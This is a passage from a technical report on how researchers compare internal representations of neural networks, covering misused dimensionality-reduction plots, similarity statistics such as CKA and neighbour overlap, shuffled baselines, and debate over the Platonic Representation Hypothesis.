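By this standard, about half of the uses of PCA and of multidimensional scaling (a method that tries to preserve distances) were full or partial misuses. UMAP had the highest misuse rate of the four main methods, and t-SNE had the most misuses. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for choosing their method.

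These rates depend on a fairly coarse judgement, because Jeon and colleagues rated each method for each type of task without considering its settings, which few papers reported. The two people who classified the papers agreed only moderately before they resolved their differences. The survey doesn't cover comparisons between neural networks, so it can't show how often those comparisons go wrong.

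Its interviews with 12 users found that eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated groups, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to other methods. The sample is small, but tuning plots this way would make side-by-side comparisons even less informative. If plots of two unrelated models looked alike in 10% of settings, someone who tried ten independent settings would have a 65% chance of finding at least one convincing pair.

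Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on these methods, who all agreed that misuse persists despite published advice. Five partly blamed the convenience of t-SNE and UMAP software, since other methods are harder to find and run. Two suggested that people may prefer pictures with clear clusters.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found that papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used simple linear methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. Researchers used the resulting plots both to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, sometimes in ways that could lead to bias. Confirming hypotheses is riskier, because someone who already expects two models to match can easily see a match in the plots.

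### What a case study is for

A plot, a steered sentence or a decoded image is a qualitative case study that can suggest a hypothesis to test. For example, a cluster containing both legal and medical text might suggest that a model represents formal style. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) similarly advises researchers to validate experimentally what they find in UMAP plots.

A single dataset whose t-SNE plot misrepresents its cluster strength is enough to refute the claim that these plots always reveal it. Similarly, clothing images decoded as recognisable digits cast doubt on stitching, even without an estimate of how often this happens. But one success can't establish a general claim, because the researcher may have left out many failures.

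Specific cases also help readers understand what a number refers to. Nielsen and colleagues' two image classifiers place trucks in different positions, which makes a mean canonical correlation of 0.55 easier to picture. The researchers compared a layer that was already two-dimensional, so they didn't have to reduce its dimensions.

A case study is more informative if the researcher decides how to choose cases before seeing the results. For example, they could show the inputs on which two models agree most, least and about average, plus a few chosen at random. They should also show plots from several random starts and perplexities, including the settings in which the pattern disappears. Each visual claim also needs a statistic computed from the original activations.

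| Claim from the plot | What to compute before flattening |
|---|---|
| The classes form separate groups | Silhouette score, and a probe's accuracy on new inputs |
| Two classes are close together | Distance between their averages, relative to the spread within each class |
| An input is an outlier | Its distance to its nearest neighbours, compared with the same distance for other inputs |
| Two models group inputs in the same way | The share of nearest neighbours they have in common |
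| Mapped activations land on their targets | Reconstruction error on new inputs, and how often the nearest real activation is the right one |

The plot also needs a control pair drawn in the same way. For a joint plot, the control can be a map fitted after shuffling which inputs go together. Shuffling leaves side-by-side plots unchanged, so their control must be two models known to use different information, such as the colour and digit networks. A researcher could remove the labels and ask colleagues to pick out the pair that supposedly shares a representation. If they can't do better than chance, the plot provides no evidence for the claim.

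## Similarity statistics and the baselines they need

Statistics computed from the original activations avoid the distortions of a t-SNE plot, but their raw scores can still be misleading. Two unrelated models can have a linear CKA of 0.1 or 0.9, depending only on the number of units and inputs. Researchers who use a statistic to check a transfer result need to know which differences between models don't affect it and what its value is for models that don't share the structure in question.

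### What each statistic ignores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each model's units, that correlate as strongly as possible. Each new pair must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either model's units doesn't change the set of possible weighted sums, so it doesn't change the score.

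Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection of one model's activations onto the other's. If N is the sum of the singular values of X′Y (the amounts by which it stretches its main directions), then

distance² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2N.

Researchers often centre both matrices and scale them to norm 1 first. The distance is then also unaffected by shifts and uniform scaling, and it ranges from 0 to √2.

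Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, it builds a table of the dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs, then correlates the two tables, usually by rank. With rank correlation and ordinary distances, a distortion that keeps all the distances in the same order does not change the score. For example, points at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line get a perfect RSA score when compared with points at 0, 1, 4 and 9, although no rotation and scaling turns one set into the other.

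Klabunde and colleagues note that the choice of dissimilarity measure affects which transformations leave RSA scores unchanged. The original version used correlations between activation vectors, which subtract each vector's average across units. A rotation can change that average, and therefore the score.

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over the inputs. Changes to the representations don't affect it if every input keeps the same k neighbours.

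| Statistic | Changes it ignores | Strictest claim that a perfect score supports |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Shifts and invertible linear maps | The same layout up to an invertible linear map |
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling | The same layout up to rotation and scale |
| Procrustes distance, after centring and scaling | Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling | The same layout up to rotation and scale |
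| RSA, with distances and ranks | Any change that keeps all distances in order | The same order of distances, and so the same neighbours |
| Neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps each input's k neighbours | The same neighbours, for that k |

None of these scores can support a claim about individual units, because they stay the same when a rotation mixes the units. To test such a claim, researchers can use a version of Procrustes distance that only allows units to be reordered. Claims about what information can be read from a representation, or whether later layers use it, still have to be tested on a task.

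Two statistics that ignore different changes to a representation are more informative than one. For example, if CCA is high and CKA is low, the models may encode much the same information with different amounts of variance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that task-irrelevant structure can dominate raw RSA enough to make functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different. It also cites a comparison across many models in which raw RSA and raw CKA correlated at only 0.64.

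### When there are more units than inputs

Kornblith and colleagues use a theorem as one of their arguments against similarity statistics that are invariant to invertible linear maps. Suppose X and Y are n × p activation matrices, each with linearly independent rows, which requires p to be at least n. Then any such statistic must give X and Y the same score against any third representation.

We can add p − n rows to each of X and Y to get square, invertible matrices X⁺ and Y⁺. Then A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is invertible, and XA = Y. Multiplying by A doesn't change the statistic, so it has the same value whether we use X or Y.

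Canonical correlation needs many more inputs than units. For unrelated Gaussian activations with d units in each model and n inputs, the average squared canonical correlation is about d/(n − 1) until d reaches n − 1, because d random directions in a space of n − 1 dimensions capture that share of any other direction, on average. A layer with 4,096 units would need about 41,000 inputs to bring the chance level down to 0.1. The variant SVCCA reduces the problem by discarding low-variance directions first, but it is no longer invariant to every invertible linear map.

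### What unrelated models score

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to linear CKA, but linear CKA's chance level also rises with width. Suppose X and Y are n × d matrices of independent standard Gaussian entries. Each entry of Y′X is a sum of n independent products, so its expected square is about n. Y′X has d² entries, so ‖Y′X‖² is about nd².

In X′X, each of the d diagonal entries is a sum of n squares. It is close to n, and its square is close to n². The other entries, nearly d² of them, are sums of unrelated products with an expected square of about n. Therefore

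‖X′X‖² ≈ dn² + d²n = dn(n + d).

The same holds for Y, so the denominator of CKA is also about dn(n + d), and

CKA ≈ nd² / (dn(n + d)) = d/(n + d).

The inflation also affects models that do share something. Suppose two models share a Gaussian signal and would have a CKA of c with unlimited inputs. A similar calculation gives a measured CKA of about (cn + d)/(n + d), which approaches 1 as d grows, for any c. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove this limit in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a separate paper from the COMPASS study.

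Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, regardless of the models' widths. The table shows all three results for 1,024 inputs.

| Units per layer | CKA, unrelated models | CKA, when c = 0.25 | Neighbour overlap, unrelated models, k = 10 |
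|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.0098 |

Real layers usually have less inflation than the CKA columns show, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The d in the formula then becomes an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. If one of 4,096 directions has half the variance and the rest share the other half equally, the effective number is about 4 and the chance level is 0.004. This may be why Armstrong and colleagues' shuffled language models had a CKA of only 0.02.

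Width still matters in practice. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models within two families on the same 1,024 images, the CKA reachable by chance rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88). RSA was the exception among their statistics, staying near zero for unrelated activations at every width in their simulations.

### Choosing the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models should correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1 for two models with two layers each.

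Adjacent layers resemble each other, so not all the comparisons are independent, but deeper models still have more opportunities to score well by luck. The search also favours layers with a high chance level, such as wide layers with evenly spread variance. Larger models tend to be both deeper and wider, so they can appear more similar for two reasons unrelated to what they represent.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

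Instead of relying on a formula, Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the activations themselves:

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including s, and take the one 95% of the way up as the threshold t.
4. Report max((s − t)/(1 − t), 0) as the calibrated score.

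Shuffling destroys the pairing between the models but preserves each model's own geometry, including its effective number of dimensions. The method works for any statistic with a maximum of 1. A calibrated score of 0 means the models' similarity was no greater than chance at the 5% level, and a perfect score remains 1.

Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.55. If t is 0.51, the calibrated score is 0.04/0.49, or about 0.08. If t is 0.02, the calibrated score is about 0.54. In the Gaussian example, t is close to d/(n + d), and the rescaling roughly recovers c, the value that unlimited inputs would give.

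When researchers report the maximum score over layers, they need to set its threshold using maxima from shuffled data. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recompute the score for every pair of layers, record the maximum, and repeat with new shuffles. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best doesn't work, because about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs would exceed their own 5% thresholds. Any other choice that depends on the scores, such as which token to use or how many neighbours to count, also needs to be repeated for each shuffle.

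The procedure takes little compute for most statistics because shuffling only relabels a table the researcher has already computed. On one older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for neighbour overlap.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence included a rise in similarity between vision and language models as the language models became more capable. But more capable models are usually also wider and deeper, so chance alone could produce some of that rise.

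Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of models, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair, they took the highest score over all combinations of layers, then correlated it with the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs. Unbiased CKA uses a formula to correct for the effect of having few inputs.

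| Statistic | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global similarity largely disappears, while agreement about neighbours grows with capability. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. They call the revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

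"Disappears" is a little strong for linear CKA, since a correlation of 0.45 still accounts for about 20% of the variation, down from 74%. The remaining trend is uncertain, though, because there are only 12 language models. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on CKA, so the weaker trend doesn't mean that the models share nothing.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and depends on how strongly. To separate these two differences, the paper builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The paper's global statistic is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

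After calibration, this overlap also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968. You et al. conclude that relational structure converges globally as well as locally.

However, if all distances differ, a minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two models that agree on nearest neighbours will therefore agree on much of the tree, so the high correlation doesn't show that they agree on the longer links.

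You and colleagues provide more informative evidence about distances. They gave less credit for a shared link when the two models disagreed about its length. Under a strict version of this rule, where a 1% disagreement removes about 63% of the credit, only about 6% of the original agreement remained at either scale. Some loss was inevitable, since the rule can only lower scores. But the trend with capability also flattened as the rule became stricter, which supports their view that models converge more on which inputs are related than on the distances between them.

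In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether the agreement about neighbours is local. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 inputs, and in a collection that small, an image's nearest neighbours may not resemble it much. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million candidates, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between models of the same type stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between vision and language models was stable.

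Neighbour overlap can be far above chance even when two models agree on very few neighbours. For example, an overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million candidates, but the models still disagree on more than 99% of neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not follow the original trend on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, although the trend partly continued on two measures of language prediction. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models capture fine differences in meaning that match human judgements, and disputes the finding that they share only coarse structure. Both findings could be right, because models can capture the same distinctions people make without retrieving the same ten images from millions.

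### Beating chance is a low bar

The shuffled baseline tests whether the models have any relationship across the inputs. The two models in the earlier t-SNE example separate ten classes of 100 photographs but arrange each class independently. Their neighbour overlap is about 0.10, while shuffled scores would stay close to the chance level of 0.010, so the models easily pass the test.

Linear CKA is even less discriminating in this case. Suppose half of each model's variance separates ten equally spaced classes, which takes nine directions, and the other half is unrelated between the models and spread evenly over 1,000 directions. CKA is then about 0.99, even though the models share only the labels. A significant result therefore can't distinguish them from models that also agree about individual photographs.

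Shuffling only within classes makes the test stricter, because each cat photograph is paired with another cat photograph and each dog with another dog. In the example, this raises the shuffled neighbour overlap to about 0.10 and the shuffled CKA to about 0.99, so the real pairing no longer scores clearly higher. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles of this kind for grouped inputs, where an ordinary shuffle may not give valid results.

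A shuffled CKA of 0.99 leaves little room to detect agreement within classes. Subtracting each class's average from the activations first helps, as does computing RSA separately within each class. Koepke and colleagues computed RSA within classes, using ImageNet photographs and detailed captions. Six language models had within-class scores of 0.94 to 0.98 with each other. Agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, so the two kinds of model seem to share more than class labels.

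That result does not fit well with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the disagreement is greatest in fine structure, because the figure for the overall order of distances was lower, at 51–58%. The within-class percentage might be high partly because vision models also agree less with each other within classes.

The groups within which inputs are shuffled should depend on the claim. A researcher who claims that two language models represent sentiment similarly might shuffle reviews only among those with the same star rating, topic and approximate length. If the score still beats the baseline, those three features can't account for all of the score. Each group needs several inputs, however, because very narrow groups leave few possible shuffles.

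### Structure that comes from the inputs

Two models can also agree because both preserve similarities already present in the inputs. Two nearly identical photographs will usually produce similar activations, even in a network with random weights. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it destroys the shared input structure along with everything else the models have in common.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, used CKA to compare the first layers of ResNets. They made two nearly random networks by adding large independent noise to the weights of a trained one. On 20 photographs, these two networks had a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and its fine-tuned copy had a CKA of only 0.95, although that pair should have been more similar.

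Their correction uses three tables of similarities between inputs, one for each model and one for the raw pixels. They use least squares to find the multiple of the pixel table that best fits each model's table, subtract it from that table, and compare the two remainders. CKA fell to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, so the trained networks scored higher, as expected.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were more alike than pairs of random networks. They trained 50 CIFAR-10 networks and compared each with the same ImageNet network, block by block. When the random networks were made by adding noise, ordinary CKA identified none of the 50 pairs as more alike than random networks in the fourth of eight blocks, while the corrected version identified all 50. From the fifth block onwards, both versions identified almost none.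 The networks may have less in common at that depth, or the correction may be too simple for layers that have transformed the input heavily.

Whether to remove input structure depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If two models both preserve the layout of the pixels, they share a representation in the geometric sense. The correction is useful when the claim is that training led both models to the same structure. Text has no obvious equivalent of the pixel table, so researchers would have to choose one, such as word overlap, and report the choice.

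### Reference pairs

If we compare a pair's similarity score with the scores of other pairs of models, we don't have to describe every irrelevant similarity in advance. These reference pairs should use the same inputs, layers and statistic as the pair of interest.

Untrained networks with the same architectures are a useful baseline because they show how much similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers and were much less similar to untrained networks, which supports the claim that training produced the similarity. Usama and Chang's language models had a higher average CKA before training than after it, which undermines that claim in their case.

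Networks trained on a different task are often a better lower baseline, since they have been through the same kind of training. For a claim about shared cues, the most relevant comparison is between two networks that perform equally well using different cues, such as Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks.

Two copies of a model trained from different random weights can provide an upper reference. If the two models being compared score 0.70, untrained networks score 0.60 and retrained copies score 0.90, the compared models are a third of the way from the lower reference to the upper one. Koepke and colleagues similarly used pairs of vision models as a reference. Vision–language pairs reached 83–92% of the vision models' agreement by CKA but 51–58% by RSA, so a score depends on the statistic even when it is measured relative to a good reference.

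Retrained copies of a model don't always get high similarity scores, as Neyshabur and colleagues found with X-ray networks. If the copies' score, used as the upper reference, is very low, then a low score for another pair is weak evidence that its representations are unusually different.

All of these scores vary with the inputs and the training run, so they need intervals. The usual bootstrap, which draws inputs with replacement, is unsuitable for neighbour overlap because any input drawn twice becomes its own nearest neighbour in both models, which raises the score. Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids this, but the chance level must be calculated for the smaller sample size. For a claim about a kind of model, the interval should also reflect variation between training runs. When the same models appear in many pairs, researchers should resample the models rather than the pairs.

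### A reporting standard

A claim that two models share a representation should come with the following:

- **The meaning of "share".** State which differences don't count, and whether the claim covers whole layers, neighbours or a particular concept.
- **Fresh inputs.** Compute the scores on inputs that played no part in fitting a map or choosing layers, and report the number of inputs and units.
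- **Two statistics with different invariances.** For example, report linear CKA and neighbour overlap, with the value of k.
- **A matched null.** Repeat every fitting and selection step after shuffling, and shuffle within classes if the claim goes beyond shared labels.
- **Lower and upper reference pairs.** Include untrained networks or networks trained on another task, as well as retrained copies of the same model.
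- **Intervals.** Give them for the pair of interest and the reference pairs, and state whether they cover variation in inputs, training runs or both.

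## How far the similarity statistics can themselves be trusted

A similarity statistic is worth reporting alongside a transfer result only if it deserves some trust, and there is a good argument that the transfer result deserves more. An internal state counts as a representation because later processing can use it. A transfer experiment directly tests whether it can, by passing the state to later processing and scoring the output. Similarity statistics only describe how activations are arranged. They often disagree with one another, and researchers decide which to believe by checking them against functional tests. On this view, researchers might as well keep the functional test and drop the statistic.

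### Use by which system?

Many philosophers tie representation to use. Ward (2026) sets out a common version, on which a physical state is a representation because of the job it does in the larger system. Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics (2018) is more detailed. In Harding's (2023) summary, a component represents a property when it carries information that correlates with the property and this helps to explain how the system performs a task that learning or selection has shaped it for. Under Rosa Cao's "representational pragmatism", researchers must be able to pick the state out reliably and get the expected effects when they manipulate it.

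Harding draws three criteria from this literature. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. For example, suppose a language model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the activations should contain information about parts of speech. Removing that information should make the model's grammaticality judgements worse in general, and correcting it for "waltzes" should lead the model to accept the sentence.

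All of this concerns what a model does with its own activations, whereas stitching tests whether a different model can use them through a new map. The first model's later layers may not use the information that makes the stitched network work, just as Usama and Chang's models may not have used the information they encoded about correctness. Someone who accepts the use theory should therefore ask for an intervention inside each model before a transfer between them.

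Even that wouldn't settle whether the models share a representation, because a theory of what makes a state a representation doesn't define when two representations are the same. Interventions could show that two models both use the gender of a sentence's subject without showing whether they encode it the same way.

### Can different networks share content?

Long before model stitching, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's content is its position in a space of neural activations, so that concepts are similar when their positions are close. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that we can compare positions in two brains only if the two spaces have the same axes. To know whether they do, we would already have to know which axes mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning was what the theory was meant to explain. *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*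 reviews the exchange.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered with an experiment in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They trained small networks to classify colours, using different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units, so the networks had no axes in common. For each network, they measured the distances between the hidden activations for all pairs of inputs, and they found that these distances were highly correlated across networks. Churchland had already taken up their method in a 1998 reply to Fodor and Lepore. The method is close to what neuroscientists now call RSA.

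Distances alone can't determine what a set of points represents, since four temperatures and four prices could have exactly the same table of distances. Comparisons between networks partly avoid this problem because both networks process the same inputs, so each point in one space corresponds to a known point in the other. But the result then describes only how the networks arrange those inputs, and doesn't show whether either network uses that arrangement.

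Nelson Goodman made a more general complaint in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (early 1970s; published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020). He pointed out that any two things are alike in some way, and that counting their shared properties doesn't show which pairs are more alike. If a property is just a class of objects, then in a universe of n objects any two of them belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so every pair is equally similar. We have to say in what respect we are comparing things, as when a pilot compares suitcases by weight and their owners compare them by destination. But Goodman argued that once we have said two suitcases weigh the same, calling them similar adds nothing.

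*Respects for Similarity* replies to Goodman that the process of comparison systematically fixes the respects in which things are similar. The same is true of a similarity statistic, whose invariances and inputs determine the respect it measures. A linear CKA of 0.8 describes how similarly two models arrange a particular set of inputs, ignoring rotation and overall scale and giving most weight to directions of high variance. Stitching accuracy measures how useful one model's representations are to one receiving model on one task. Goodman's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer transfer to similarity statistics as evidence. It applies to any claim that two models "share" representations without saying in what respect, whichever kind of evidence is offered.

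Another of his examples bears on claims that many models converge. One disc is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red. Every pair has a colour in common, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, suppose u, v and w are uncorrelated attributes with equal variance, and three models represent (u, v), (v, w) and (w, u). Every pair of models has a linear CKA of 0.5 and would pass a transfer test on the attribute it shares, even though no attribute is common to all three.

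### Grading the statistics by function

As the objection says, researchers do grade similarity statistics by function. The standard design dates from 2021, when Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked that a statistic respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity).

In one test of sensitivity, principal components were deleted from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of lowest variance. A deletion counted as detected once the statistic showed a bigger change than retraining the model from different random weights would produce. CKA detected the deletion only after 97% of the components were gone, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance detected it at 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and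 a weighted form of CCA at 55%, with accuracy at 75%. But weighted CCA failed on specificity, because it measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two retrained copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

Ding and colleagues then turned these checks into a benchmark with 30,480 examples. In each set, they took the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference, measured every other representation's distance from it, and correlated those distances with the differences in accuracy. The table gives rank correlations for some of the tests.

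| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's starting weights and layer | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT's starting weights and deleted components | Sentiment (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT's fine-tuning run | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
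| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| An image classifier's training run | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The HANS results are the best argument against dropping the statistics. HANS tests whether a model wrongly concludes that one sentence implies another because the two share words. The 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the HANS examples ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the statistics only on ordinary sentences, yet the statistics still tracked the differences on HANS. A transfer test scored on ordinary sentences probably wouldn't have revealed these differences, because accuracy on those sentences didn't. Ding and colleagues also argue against defining dissimilarity by a handful of probes, which may not capture all the differences between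 two representations.

The correlations in the last three rows, however, are too low to be of practical use. The benchmark's design is also biased, because it penalizes a statistic for distinguishing two networks that reach the same accuracy by relying on different cues. Good results on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a statistic can detect shared features.

*ReSi* (Klabunde et al., 2024) widened the testing by applying six tests to 24 similarity measures, using models of images, text and graphs. Some tests base the right answer on how the networks were trained, for instance with or without a shortcut in the data, which partly avoids the bias. No measure did best across all the tests.

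Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, measured how closely each pair of models matched in their classifications and mistakes, and correlated this with the pair's similarity scores. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA. Linear predictivity measures how well a regression predicts one model's activations from the other's. It is the most like a transfer test of these statistics, because it is the closest to a label-free stitch, but it was among the worst guides to whether two models behave alike.

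Bo and colleagues also found that similarity statistics disagree with one another. Their average correlation was 0.58, against 0.85 for different measures of behaviour. The second figure overstates how well the behavioural measures agree, because two of them can't disagree. One counts the images that exactly one of the two models gets right, and the other, the agreement score, is 1 minus twice that count divided by the number of images. All of the behavioural measures also start from the same classifiers, whereas the similarity statistics are designed to ignore different changes. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods", and having so many methods does let researchers pick one that favours their conclusion. Choosing the statistic before seeing the results would prevent this.

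The relation between CKA and behaviour also depends on the inputs, so a statistic validated on one kind of image may not be valid for another. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets in *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. Similarity correlated strongly with differences in task performance when a dataset covered a single domain, such as flowers. The correlation varied widely for datasets that mixed domains and was consistently low for specialised ones such as medical images.

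### Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can use model recovery to test a similarity score without choosing a functional standard. They generate data from a known model, then check whether they can identify that model from a list of candidates using only the score.

Neuroscientists rank artificial networks by how well they match recordings from the brain. To test this method, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with an artificial network and compared it with six candidates, one of which had the same architecture and, in most cases, different starting weights. Linear CKA ranked the right architecture first for the targets they tested, although some wrong ones came close. Linear regression was right for most layers but not all. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, it scored the recurrent network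 CORnet-S above the right architecture. A neuroscientist using the same method on a brain would have wrongly inferred that it had recurrent connections. Both scores identified networks better with realistic images than with images of texture and noise.

In a harder test, Han and colleagues left out the target's exact architecture and asked only whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer. Across three target networks, CKA showed no significant difference between the two classes at 15 layers, while regression showed none at 10, so CKA did not outperform regression on every test.

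These failures matter more for neuroscience than for claims about shared representations. Two different architectures can learn the same representation, and a good statistic should then give them the same score.

Model recovery works less well when the score depends on a fitted map and the data are noisy. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used 4.5 million human judgements of which of three photographs was the odd one out. They fitted a linear map to the activations of each of 20 vision models to predict people's choices. They then used each fitted model to generate artificial choices, as variable as real people's, and refitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch. The model that had generated the choices should have predicted new ones best.

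With a few thousand artificial choices, the model that had generated them won less than 20% of the time, even though it was on the list of candidates. Guessing would give 5%. The figure was still below 50% with 100,000 choices and below 80% with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, with a version of CLIP often winning when another model had generated the data. Giving every model the same number of features didn't help. Restricting the map made the right model easier to identify, but also made all the models worse at predicting people's choices.

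Avitan and Golan fit a map to the task's answers and use it to score performance on new images. In this report's terms, the map is task-trained, so their result counts against transfer, not against fixed statistics such as CKA. However, an odd-one-out choice carries little information, and they warn that the problem could be more or less severe with neural recordings.

### Changing the score without the function

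Fixed statistics such as CKA have their own weaknesses. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a similarity measure in deep learning* that moving some of the activations can change CKA greatly while a linear classifier still separates the classes. They also modified networks to change their CKA values without much effect on what the networks did.

Moving a single input's activation can sharply lower linear CKA without changing the model's outputs. Suppose a layer's activations for 1,001 inputs vary equally in 100 directions, and a copy of the layer differs only in that one input's activation is moved along an extra direction that the later layers ignore. If the move is about 13 times as long as a typical activation's distance from the mean, linear CKA between the original and the copy falls from 1 to about 0.5. For p directions and n inputs, it approaches √p/(n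 − 1) as the move gets longer, which is 0.01 in this example. Neighbour overlap with k = 10 would stay at about 0.999, because the move affects only the few inputs that had the moved one as a neighbour. Researchers can guard against this problem by recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs and by also reporting a local statistic such as neighbour overlap.

The score can also stay the same when the network changes. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra objective that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. CKA was 0.976 both among ordinary networks and between ordinary and specialised ones, and RSA and a Procrustes score didn't change significantly either. But a measure of how the units' responses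 relate to one another fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The difference had a modest effect on accuracy on heavily blurred digits, which was 31.8% for the ordinary networks and 28.2% for the specialised ones.

This insensitivity is unsurprising, since all three statistics ignore rotations, or nearly do. It becomes a problem when someone infers from a high score that two networks work in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute contradictory RSA findings to this kind of mistaken inference about mechanism. Transfer tests have the same limitation, because a linear stitch can undo the rotation. Showing that two networks share circuits requires comparing their individual units and connections.

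### Two senses of "independent"

The objection to separate statistics confuses two meanings of "independent". A statistic can be independent of a particular transfer result, meaning that researchers computed it without the labels, the map or the data that produced the result. It can also be independent of function altogether, meaning that neither its interpretation nor the reasons for trusting it depend on what networks can do.

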